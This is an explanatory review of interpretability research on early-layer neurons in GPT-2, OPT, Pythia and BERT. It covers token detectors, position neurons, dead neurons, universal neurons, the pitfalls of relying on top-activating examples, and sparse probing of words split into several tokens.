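Gibson followed the calculation all the way to the neurons of layer 0 in GPT-2 Small, for heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of text. The method begins by separating each head's attention into a positional kernel and a content factor. The positional kernel is the set of attention weights that the head would have if all the tokens were identical. The content factor measures how strongly a particular token attracts the head. The attention weight at position i is then

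weight_i = kernel_i × content_i / Σ_j (kernel_j × content_j).

For example, suppose a text has three tokens, with kernel weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and content factors of 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.5. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.9, gives attention weights of 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26. The split is approximate because LayerNorm mixes position and content, but the error typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

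Gibson found three kinds of kernel among the 12 heads. Some concentrate on nearby tokens, some weight the whole text about equally, and some decay slowly with distance. The method uses six of the slowly decaying heads: 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

Attention is difficult to analyze because each weight depends on all the other tokens through the sum in the denominator. That sum is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel. If a head averages over many tokens and none has a very large content factor, the sum should hardly change from one passage to another. If we treat the tokens as independent draws, its standard deviation is proportional to √Σ kernel². This is 0.045 for a kernel spread evenly over 500 tokens and 0.45 for one spread evenly over five, so the broad head's denominator varies a tenth as much.

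In tests on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, the denominators did cluster around a typical value, more tightly for some heads than others. They varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8, because these heads give more weight to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and texts differ in how many stop words they contain. This weighting may also explain part of the AUROC that Kamoda and colleagues found for heads 0 and 6, since stop words belong to many common pairs. But head 8 does not fit that explanation, because its AUROC was only 0.44.

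Once the denominators are treated as constants, a head's output becomes a plain sum over the surrounding tokens. Gibson took the constants from a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words and combined the six heads into what he calls the contextual circuit. For each neuron,

input from context ≈ Σ_i kernel_i × contribution(token_i).

Each token's contribution is its embedding multiplied by the heads' output matrices and then by the neuron's input weights. Every neuron therefore has a second list of 50,257 scores, for the tokens around the current one. If 200 surrounding tokens each have a kernel weight of 0.005 and 20 of them contribute 8, the total is 0.8. A single such token would add only 0.04, so a neuron of this kind responds to evidence accumulated over many tokens.

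To look for neurons with strong contributions, Gibson set the current token to " the", placed it halfway through the context window, and kept the neurons whose twentieth-largest contribution exceeded 5. One of them separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest contributions come from tokens such as "UK", "favour", "centre", "organisation" and "NHS", and its lowest from "favor", "color", "center", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the weights revealed a response that the text could not have shown. (Gibson numbers it 704 in the main text but 300 in a figure, which anyone looking it up should know.)

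Other neurons on the list respond to astronomy, religion, computer code, American football, cryptocurrency and legal language. For the astronomy neuron, number 508, "universe" and "Universe" in the surrounding text contribute most when the current token is " the". Someone who saw only that the neuron was active near these words might mistake it for a token detector.

These neurons are strong evidence that layer 0 neurons do more than detect tokens. The token " the" is the same in text about London and text about Texas, so a neuron that detected only the current token would receive the same input in both. The Commonwealth neuron receives different inputs because the attention heads summarize the text before the neuron acts. Such a neuron could not exist in layer 0 of a Pythia model, where the MLP receives a single token.

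These neurons still perform a simple calculation. Each token contributes a fixed amount of evidence for or against a topic, and the neuron receives the weighted sum. Word order matters only because the kernel gives nearer tokens more weight. So the neurons contradict the prediction that layer 0 can represent only simple properties, but they are consistent with the argument that its computations are short enough to follow.

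The number of neurons that behave like this is less certain. Gibson reports hundreds in a layer of 3,072. DeepSeek R1, a language model, wrote the labels from each neuron's top 50 tokens, and Gibson instructed it to leave out offensive neurons and those dominated by odd fragments. The published list therefore can't be used to estimate the share of context-sensitive neurons that have a clear meaning. Some labels fit only some of their neuron's tokens. The tokens for "Medical Symptoms and Conditions" include "headache" and "malaria", but also "famous", "surprising" and "Genius". At least seven neurons have labels related to programming, so none of them alone can be called the model's representation of code.

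Gibson tested the approximation by comparing its predictions with the six heads' actual contributions to each neuron on 1,000 texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 14%. The predictions were consistently too low for the religion neuron on the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words. The test covered only these six heads, with " the" inserted as the current token, so it did not measure how much the other six heads add or how often the context outweighs the current token in ordinary text. A neuron could well be sensitive to astronomy and still respond mainly to a handful of tokens, so these findings do not rule out the token detectors that appear in activation records.

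### The last layer of the same model

In the final MLP of GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the outputs are easy to relate to the vocabulary, but the inputs are hard to relate to it because they have passed through 12 attention layers and 11 MLPs. Output weights have therefore been most useful in late layers. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 Large has output weights that line up with the embedding of " an". Gurnee and colleagues also used weight patterns to identify neurons that make the model's predictions more or less spread out without favouring a particular group of tokens.

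Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, attempted a description of the whole final layer. He recorded activations on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and divided the layer's output among groups of neurons. He named 27 of the 3,072 neurons and wrote out their behaviour as a short program:

- Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most tokens, and each responds to a different sign of ordinary text, such as the middle of a clause or a concrete reference.
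- One "exception" neuron is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mainly where the continuation is hard to predict, such as after a fragment of a word.
- Four neurons are nearly always active together with the exception neuron. As a group, the five raise the scores of "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma.
- Ten neurons mostly lower the scores of wrong candidates.
- Five neurons respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

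The number of active consensus neurons predicts whether the final MLP helps. The MLP raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven neurons was active, and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were. The effect changed from positive to negative between four and five active neurons.

Balogh calls this a routing program, though the exception neuron itself does no routing. Setting it to zero changed perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%. Balogh accepts this and describes the neuron as a readable sign of a decision spread over many other neurons. The remaining 3,040 or so neurons have no individual descriptions. To test whether they store facts, he added up their contributions on 160 prompts, such as one about the capital of France. The right answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts.

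So fewer than 1% of the neurons in the last layer have a legible role, and finding even these took half a million tokens of recorded activity. For layer 0, Gibson labeled many more neurons using the weights and one text. But the two counts aren't directly comparable, because Gibson's labels describe which surrounding tokens raise a neuron's activation, while Balogh also measured how predictions changed when he removed groups of neurons. A layer 0 neuron with a clear list of tokens might be just as hard to interpret as most last-layer neurons when judged by its effect on predictions.

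Balogh also searched the earlier layers for a similar program and found none. He measured the overlap between pairs of neurons, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The highest overlap was between 0.06 and 0.16 in layers 0 to 3, compared with 0.998 among the named neurons in layer 11. But for an automatic selection of neurons in layer 11, the figure was only 0.123. A search that misses the known structure in layer 11 cannot rule out something similar in layer 0. His results come from one model and one kind of text. He predicts that deeper models have the same structure in their last layer, which would be layer 47 in GPT-2 XL, but this is untested.

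### What the weights leave open

Ranking tokens by input weights ignores how often each token occurs. If "Universe" and a fragment from an old web forum both score 4, the neuron will look like a detector of two tokens, although in practice one of them may account for nearly all its activity. Attention makes the problem worse, because the weights describe how a neuron would respond to any combination of tokens, and only a tiny fraction of those combinations occurs in real text. Even Gibson needed a calibration text to fix the denominators, and computer code would have given different values for some heads.

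The weights of layer 0 also cannot show what later layers do with a neuron's output, and a neuron with a large output may have little effect on the model's predictions. In Balogh's study, the five neurons that favour function words produced 54% of the final MLP's output, by size, on the tokens where the exception neuron was strongly active, but removing them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Size is probably an even weaker guide to a neuron's importance in layer 0, because later layers can still amplify, cancel or leave unused its output.

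Kamoda, Gibson and Balogh all worked on GPT-2 Small, and nobody appears to have published the same analyses for XL. The closest work is in OpenAI's 2023 project by Bills and colleagues. According to the project's list of contributions, Dan Mossing experimented with explanations based on token weights and worked on tools for viewing the connection weights between neurons. He also compared neurons with simple token baselines to find those that did something more interesting, including neurons that respond to similes.

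No obvious technical obstacle prevents repeating the analysis on XL. It shares Small's design, so the six-term formula applies unchanged to each of its 25 first-layer heads. Gibson's method works only if some of those heads spread their attention widely and have stable denominators. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so the method would need new measurements. The number of context-sensitive neurons in XL's layer 0 is also unknown.

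## What activation records show: neurons for tokens, phrases and positions

To find out what activates a neuron in practice, a researcher can run the model on a large collection of text, record every neuron's activation at every token, and check how much of this activity the current token explains. The weights alone cannot show this. Early neurons are usually described as token detectors because of such records. The most careful counts come from studies of Meta's OPT language models and of retrained copies of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

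### Testing whether a neuron detects a token

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so a million tokens of text produce about 307 billion activations, or 1.2 terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore tend to keep only summaries, such as a lookup table of a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. If a neuron responded only to the token "Universe", its table would have one high entry, and all the others would be at or slightly below zero.

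A neuron's average activation on a token doesn't show how reliably it responds, since an average of 1 could come from an activation of 1 every time or of 2 half the time. Precision and recall measure reliability directly. Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that fall on the token, and recall is the share of the token's occurrences on which the neuron activates. EleutherAI applies these terms to a description of a feature rather than to the feature itself, which swaps the two measures. Its example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as a detector of "stop" gives high recall but low precision, because "stop" also occurs in many other places. Adding "after 'don't'" to the description gives high precision but low recall, because it leaves out "won't".

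The third measure is the share of variance explained by token identity:

share = 1 − Σ_t p_t · Var(activation | t) / Var(activation)

where p_t is the fraction of the text that consists of token t. This is the score that Gurnee and colleagues used for their yes-or-no labels, but with a separate group for every token. It is 1 if the neuron always has the same activation on the same token, and 0 if knowing the token doesn't help to predict the activation at all.

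The following invented record covers one neuron and a million tokens.

| Token (invented counts) | Occurrences | Times active | Activation when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 200 | 190 | 2 |
| galaxy | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |
| All others | 998,800 | 10 | 1 |

For the claim that this neuron detects "Universe", recall is 190/200, or 95%, and precision is 190/250, or 76%. Widening the claim to "Universe or galaxy" raises precision to 96% but cuts recall to 20%, because the neuron is inactive on most occurrences of "galaxy". Token identity explains 88% of the variance (1 − 96/820), since the squared deviations sum to about 820 when measured from the overall average and about 96 when measured from each token's own average.

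The measures can give very different results. Suppose the neuron also has a tiny activation of 0.05 on 2,000 scattered tokens. If anything above zero counts as active, precision drops from 76% to 8%, but the share of variance stays at 88% because squaring makes these small activations negligible. Precision therefore depends heavily on the threshold for "active". The share of variance needs no threshold, but it can be high even when there is a lot of weak activity elsewhere.

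Precision also depends on the text. In a million tokens from astronomy websites, "galaxy" might be ten times as common. If the same neuron still activated on 5% of those occurrences of the word, its recall would be unchanged, but its precision would be 27%.

Rare tokens can inflate the share of variance that the lookup table appears to explain, because a token that occurs once in the sample always matches its own average exactly. A fair test would build the table on one part of the text and apply it to another.

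### A model of Wikipedia text

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, introduced a description of MLP neurons that many later papers have adopted or disputed. They call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. An input that matches the key retrieves the value, and the activation determines how much of it the model adds. These terms only rename the parts of the neuron formula. The paper's empirical claim is that each key matches patterns in text that people can recognize, and that each value favours the tokens likely to come next.

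Geva and colleagues tested the claim on a 16-layer model that Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli had trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer and a vocabulary of roughly 270,000 tokens, more than five times the size of GPT-2's. They picked 160 neurons at random, ten from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 prefixes (sentence beginnings) in the training sentences that activated it most strongly at their last word. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern "shallow", such as a repeated word or phrase, or "semantic", such as a common topic.

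The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 0 to 8 (numbered 1 to 9 in the paper, which counts from one), and semantic patterns became more common from layer 9 onwards. One neuron in layer 0 had top prefixes that ended in "substitutes", while a neuron in the last layer responded to passages that were about television shows but shared no word.

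The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 4. Of these, 21 end in "press". They mention players who press a button, a newspaper interview and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press, so they share the word itself rather than a meaning. The annotator also marked a news theme in four prefixes, three of which end in "press". The other three prefixes fitted no pattern. Two of them end in "switched", but the rules required three prefixes for a pattern.

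In a second experiment, which did not rely on human judgment, Geva and colleagues took the top 50 prefixes for each of 1,600 neurons, removed the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed it more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers. This is consistent with neurons in the lower layers responding mainly to the most recent words.

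The evidence on values was much weaker in the lower layers. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output table and checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the neuron's strongest example. The tokens almost never matched in layers 0 to 9. In later layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, against a chance level of 0.0004%. The researchers suggest that the lower layers may use a different internal code from the output table. If so, the comparison cannot show what those neurons do.

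The 25 prefixes are also a tiny part of each neuron's activity. On a random sample of text, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active at once. The average neuron is therefore active on at least a tenth of all tokens, or some 10 million times over the training text, and the annotators saw about one in 400,000 of those activations. We know that the word "press" dominates the "press" neuron's strongest activations, but not what triggers its weaker ones or whether it activates on every "press".

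### Counting detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by counting all activations. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on over 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, online discussions and code. OPT's neurons use ReLU, a function that changes every negative number to exactly zero, so a neuron counts as active whenever its activation isn't zero.

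Their rule for finding token detectors has three steps:

1. Keep the neurons for which between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of all activations.
2. For each of these neurons, keep only the tokens on which it activates at least 95% of the time.
3. Accept the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The second step sets a minimum recall for each token, and the third sets a minimum precision for the group. The invented neuron above passes the first step because "Universe" and "galaxy" account for 96% of its activations. The second step removes "galaxy", and the neuron fails the third step because "Universe" alone accounts for only 76% of its activations.

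Even under this strict rule, OPT-66b has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word. For example, one detects "title", "titles" and "Title" with and without a leading space, and another detects eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself".

These neurons are still a small minority. One of the paper's examples is neuron number 35,511 in its layer, so a layer of OPT-66b has more than 35,000 neurons, and the token detectors in the whole model would fill less than a sixth of one layer. The rule excludes neurons that respond to six or more unrelated tokens, and neurons that activate on a token only in certain contexts. It therefore gives a conservative count of neurons that are easy to describe, and doesn't show what the others do.

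Voita and colleagues found that different layers of OPT-66b detect different tokens. No single layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover over 10,000, and most of the tokens detected in each layer are not detected in any earlier one. If GPT-2 XL is similar, the absence of a "Universe" detector in layer 0 would be weak evidence that the model has none, because the detector might be in a later layer, such as layer 3.

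The researchers repeated the count for sequences of two and three tokens. Larger models again had more specialized neurons, and each layer again covered mostly new sequences. For these longer phrases, the gap between large and small models was even wider. (Early neurons that activate on several unrelated phrases are a separate matter, which probing studies have examined.)

### Dead neurons, and why GPT-2 has no clear equivalent

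Voita and colleagues found that many of OPT's early neurons never activated on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens. They call these neurons dead. In some layers of OPT-66b, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the remaining neurons activated most rarely.

A dead neuron may simply have a very rare trigger. If its trigger occurs once in 20 million tokens on average, the neuron will stay inactive in about 37% of samples of that size. Voita and colleagues accept this possibility and think it fits their explanation. They argue that early layers represent shallow patterns such as words, and that there are few enough of these for a large model to give some of them their own neurons. Later layers have to represent many more ideas and must spread them over the available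 neurons.

A layer with 70% of its neurons unused is not short of neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the view that early layers share neurons among features because they have too few. But OPT-66b has more than five times as many neurons per layer as GPT-2 XL, and smaller OPT models had a lower share of dead neurons, so GPT-2 XL may still be short of neurons even though OPT-66b isn't.

Counting dead neurons in XL would first require a definition of "dead". In OPT, a dead neuron never adds anything to the residual stream, so deleting it wouldn't change the model's output on any text in the sample. GPT-2's GELU seldom returns exactly zero. If a neuron's input moved between −3 and −0.75, its activation would stay negative, varying between about −0.004 and −0.17. The neuron would still add a varying amount of its output vector to the residual stream, and later layers could use that variation.

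The figure of 70% cannot be carried over to GPT-2. A researcher could call a GPT-2 neuron dead if its activation never rises above zero, as Gurnee and colleagues' definition of "active" would imply, or if its contribution never varies by more than some small amount. The two definitions could give very different counts. Training also differs, because a ReLU neuron that is inactive on a text receives no correction from it, while a GELU neuron with a moderately negative input still receives a small one.

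Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons, and its early neurons respond to many more tokens. It is also the only one that applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each layer, so it should resemble the other OPT models in this respect, but this case shows that a small design difference can change how interpretable the early neurons look.

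### What a token detector adds to the residual stream

Voita and colleagues expected token detectors to promote words likely to come next, and many do. A detector of "weather" has output weights that line up with "patterns" and "conditions", and a detector of "school" promotes "district". But the tokens these neurons suppress most are often the ones that activate them. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output weights point away from the triggering tokens.

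The researchers conclude that the output serves to remove information about the current word once the model begins to prepare a prediction. Earlier accounts had assumed that later additions only bury this information. The measurement is stronger evidence that the output points away from the current word than that its purpose is to remove information. GPT-2 uses the same token table for input and output, so this output also makes the current word less likely to be predicted next. Since few words occur twice in a row, this could improve predictions whether or not any later layer needs the information removed.

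Gurnee and colleagues found a related pattern in a different kind of neuron in their retrained GPT-2 models. Almost all the neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, so each neuron reduces the component of the residual stream that activates it. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. They cannot be token detectors like those in OPT, because no single word is that common. The researchers list the pattern among the results they don't fully understand.

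They also suggest that token neurons add information as an "extended embedding". The embedding table has a separate vector for each variant of a word, such as "on" and "On", and neurons that activate on several variants can add a shared representation. This is compatible with suppression, since a neuron could remove part of the original embedding while adding something more useful for later layers. Neither group of researchers tested whether one neuron does both.

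### Neurons that respond to position

Some neurons in OPT respond to where a token is, regardless of what it is. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between position and activity, which measures how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the neuron is active. If f_i is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position i, and f is its overall frequency across T positions, then

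I = (1/T) Σ_i [f_i log(f_i / f) + (1 − f_i) log((1 − f_i) / (1 − f))].

A neuron that activates equally often at every position scores 0. One that activates at every position in the first half of a text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers kept neurons that scored above 0.05. On texts of 2,048 tokens, a neuron that activates at exactly the first ten positions scores about 0.03, so this cutoff excludes it even though position completely determines its activity. Their results therefore describe neurons that respond to fairly broad ranges of positions.

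In the smaller OPT models, many position neurons oscillate, switching on and off repeatedly over the length of the text. The second layer of OPT-125m has ten such neurons whose active ranges are shifted copies of one another and together cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion or more parameters have no oscillating neurons and rely on broader distinctions, such as whether a position is before or after a certain point. The oscillating pattern also takes a long time to learn. In a retrained 125-million-parameter model, it was absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches and present after 300,000.

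Gurnee and colleagues repeated this search on their GPT-2 models and found that position neurons are concentrated in layers 0 to 2. They call these neurons unexpected, because the model already adds a position embedding before layer 0 and could have learned the same information in that embedding.

Voita and colleagues point out that position neurons are a counterexample to the key-value description. Their activity does not depend on a pattern in the text, and their output weights do not seem to favour any meaningful set of next words. They also show that not every early neuron with a simple explanation is a token detector.

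### Which neurons reappear when GPT-2 is trained again

If a neuron's role depends only on chance events in training, another model trained on the same text probably won't have a similar neuron. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on their retrained models, five versions of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a mixed collection of text. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four of the same size whose activations correlated most closely with its own, and averaged the four correlations.

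With tens of thousands of candidates, some neurons would correlate by chance, so the researchers repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted the result. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, which would imply a low figure for XL. But size cannot be the only factor, because Pythia 160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small, and only 1.26% of its neurons were universal.

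The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Several of the families that the researchers identified are concentrated near the input:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Layers where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | 0 and 1 |
| Position | A range of positions in the text | 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma | 4 to 6 |
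| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular part of the network |

Unigram neurons were the most common family. They are token detectors, defined by a looser rule than the one used for OPT. For 18 of the 26 letters, some unigram neurons respond most strongly to the letter alone and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to topics or kinds of text, such as places in Japan or medical abstracts.

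The previous-token neurons could in principle occur as early as layer 0, but they were most common in layers 4 to 6, which suggests that GPT-2 Medium processes the current token before its neighbours. This is only a tendency, since Gibson's neurons in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small already respond to long stretches of surrounding text.

Many unigram neurons have near duplicates that activate on the same word. Some of these respond differently depending on whether the letters form a whole word, begin a longer one or occur inside one. Very few have nearly identical weights, so most are not literal copies. The researchers consider it more likely that the duplicates respond to the same common words but different rarer triggers, or that the model combines several imperfect detectors to reduce error. In either case, calling any one of them "the neuron for" a word would be misleading, and removing one might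 change very little.

Only a few neurons passed the test. Most of the others have inputs distributed roughly like a bell curve, with a kurtosis (a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values) of about 3. A neuron whose input took one value on 200 tokens in a million and another value on the rest would have a kurtosis of about 5,000. So the typical neuron in these models behaves very differently from a detector of a rare token. However, the paper's summary compares neurons within their own layer, so it doesn't show whether layer 0 has an unusually large share of detectors.

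### When the strongest examples mislead

Published claims about a neuron often rest on a short list of the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how such a list can make a neuron seem to have a clear meaning that disappears when the text changes. BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018. For every sentence, the researchers took the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence, and treated each of its 768 numbers as a neuron.

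The Quora questions with the highest values for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron and no sign that it was incomplete.

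To see how common this was, the researchers labelled the top ten sentences for 25 random neurons, along with lists of random sentences, without knowing which lists were which. Two people independently found a pattern in 80% of the neuron lists and 14% of the random-sentence lists. Each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections. The labellers also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. So a readable list of top examples is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit, because arbitrary mixtures produce one about as often.

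Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Another part is that each collection covers only a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using only its vector.

These results don't apply directly to token detectors in GPT-2. The vectors summarize whole sentences in the last layer of a different kind of model, and the numbers in them are not MLP neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the same thing happens in earlier layers, but they base this only on an informal look at layers 2 and 7. Ten sentences can also share a topic, length or style by accident, but 21 of 25 random prefixes are extremely unlikely to end in "press", so the word clearly matters to that neuron's strongest activations.

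The further claim that nothing else activates the neuron may be an illusion. In the invented record, "Universe" would fill the list of the 25 strongest examples, so the neuron would appear to have a precision of 100% instead of 76%. A researcher can catch this error by sampling from the full range of activations. Of the 60 weaker examples with an activation of 1, none is "Universe" and 50 are "galaxy". Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing on several text collections, which would show whether a neuron that detects "press" in Wikipedia responds to something else in computer code.

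The OPT count meets both requirements fairly well, since it includes every activation and several kinds of text. It is weaker for rare tokens. If a token occurs fewer than 20 times in the sample, a neuron reaches 95% recall only by activating every time, and a few occurrences can't show whether it would do so in other contexts.

Neurons that respond to context also need a check of how much variance token identity explains. Gibson's Commonwealth neuron receives different inputs on " the" in British and American texts, but a lookup table gives " the" a single average. The check would reveal the variation lost in that average if the sample contained enough of both kinds of text.

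### Later work, and what is known about XL

Nobody appears to have repeated the OPT count on GPT-2 in 2025 or 2026. The key-value description remains in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends it against that newer method. The closest recent parallel to the results on depth is *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which compared neurons in protein models, whose tokens are amino acids, with a list of yes-or-no properties. Neurons in early layers matched these properties better than those in later layers did. The most frequent match in every part of the network was a single amino acid, but many neurons in the middle and late layers matched whether a position lay in a repeated segment.

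This agrees with the language results, but dedicating neurons to single tokens is easier in protein models. Proteins are built from about 20 common amino acids, so a model with thousands of neurons can have many detectors for each one, whereas a layer of GPT-2 XL has fewer neurons than the vocabulary has tokens. Even in the protein models, some neurons that favoured one amino acid activated on it only in particular contexts.

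For GPT-2 XL, OpenAI has published a summary of the token lookup table for each neuron, along with lists of the tokens most strongly connected to it by weight. Bills and colleagues used the tables as a baseline for GPT-4's written explanations. Those explanations generally scored low, and their scores fell with depth, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a Bau Lab course page about the project. The tables make it easy to find candidate token detectors in layer 0 but can't confirm them, because their averages don't show how often a neuron activates on a token or how much its activation varies.

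Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall on XL for written explanations, not for token identity. Among the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations scored best, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50.

Existing counts of token detectors lead to different predictions for XL's first layer. In the smaller OPT models, the number of token detectors rises over the first layers and then falls, and only models with 13 billion parameters or more already have many in the first layer. XL has about 1.6 billion parameters, so if it follows the OPT pattern, layer 0 should have few. However, Gurnee and colleagues found unigram neurons mainly in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 Medium, which suggests that layer 0 of XL should have many. GPT-2 Medium is much closer to XL in design and training text, but Gurnee and colleagues counted only universal neurons and used a looser definition.

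Testing these predictions would not require running all of XL. Voita and colleagues recorded the activations of much larger models on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time, and layers 0 to 3 of XL contain only 25,600 neurons.

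## What probes show about words split into several tokens

The tokens in a model's vocabulary often don't match whole words. For example, a tokenizer at the AI company Anthropic split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". The embedding of "arian" is the same in every word with that ending, so a model can identify the word only after combining "arian" with the token before it. Phrases such as "social security" pose the same problem, because a detector of "security" responds whether the text is about pensions or burglar alarms.

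Kamoda and colleagues found that some attention heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small link the pieces of words split into several tokens. To learn what the model then does with the combined information, researchers have mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations.

### Where the term "detokenization" comes from

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the name "de-tokenization" to a pattern in the early layers of Anthropic's own models. One neuron activated on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Three others activated on "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none activated on the English word. They concluded that early neurons often turn the tokenizer's artificial units into meaningful ones.

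They found these neurons in models that they had designed to be easier to interpret. In place of GELU, the models used the softmax linear unit,

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x contains the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax makes the neurons compete. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, which penalizes a feature that is spread over many neurons. In a blinded test on models with up to 40 layers, people who spent a minute or two on each neuron found a plausible meaning for about 60% of the neurons in these models and about 35% in ordinary ones.

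The early layers benefited most. Elhage and colleagues report that they had made almost no progress with early neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort. GPT-2 XL is an ordinary model in this sense, so the best-known examples of detokenization give little evidence of how easily one could find such neurons in it. The researchers later lost confidence in their test because it relied on each neuron's strongest activations.

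### How sparse probing works

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for such neurons in seven ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its method, sparse probing, allows a classifier to use at most k neurons from a layer. If a₁ to a_k are their activations, the probe answers yes when

w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k + c > 0.

Training sets the weights w and the constant c. If the probe is accurate with only one neuron, that neuron separates the feature well by itself. If accuracy rises as k increases, the added neurons hold information that the first one lacks.

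Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of GPT-2 XL has 43.7 billion possible sets of three, far too many to train a probe on each. A faster method is to rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature, and keep the top k. In the Pythia study, this worked about as well as much slower methods.

The study tested 21 compound words, including "social security", "prime factors" and "credit card". For each, the researchers aimed to collect 2,000 short excerpts that ended in the compound, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in its second word preceded by a different word. The probe received the activations at the last token.

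They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The contrasting excerpts make it hard for a plain token detector to score well. A neuron that activated on every "security" would detect all 2,000 cases of "social security" but also produce 4,000 false positives, giving it a recall of 1, a precision of one third and an F1 of only 0.5.

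Many single neurons nevertheless separated a compound from its contrasting excerpts almost perfectly. The study's tabulated scores are averages over more than 100 features, including compound words, grammar and programming languages. They use the best layer for each feature and model.

| Neurons allowed (k) | F1, neurons ranked by difference | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.573 |
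| 2 | 0.857 | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.712 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.755 |

The first well-chosen neuron accounts for most of a probe's score. But a probe on eight random neurons reaches 0.755, so a fairly high score is weak evidence that a model has neurons dedicated to a feature. For compound words, accuracy varied with the number of neurons probed in a similar way in small and large models, which suggests that the larger Pythia models do not have more neurons dedicated to these phrases.

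Accuracy can also rise with k for reasons other than superposition. A probe for athletes might combine separate neurons for baseball and hockey players. A probe for living female soccer players might combine one neuron for each part of that description. Each of those neurons could have a single clear meaning, so the researchers had to examine what else activated the neurons their probes selected.

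Sparse probes did poorly on prefixes and suffixes, although probes that could use a whole layer were fairly accurate. According to the researchers, this is because being a prefix or suffix is a property of a single token, and the embedding already contains that information, so the model has little need for a dedicated neuron.

### Neurons that respond to many phrases

When the researchers tested the compound-word neurons on ordinary text, the neurons were much less precise than they had appeared. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M activates on "factors" in "prime factors", but also on "Coven" after "International" and on many unrelated phrases. The probe could not have shown this because every contrasting excerpt for "prime factors" contained either "prime" or "factors" in the relevant place.

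A list of this neuron's top examples would have been no more reliable. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only that list would probably have called it a neuron for a German word.

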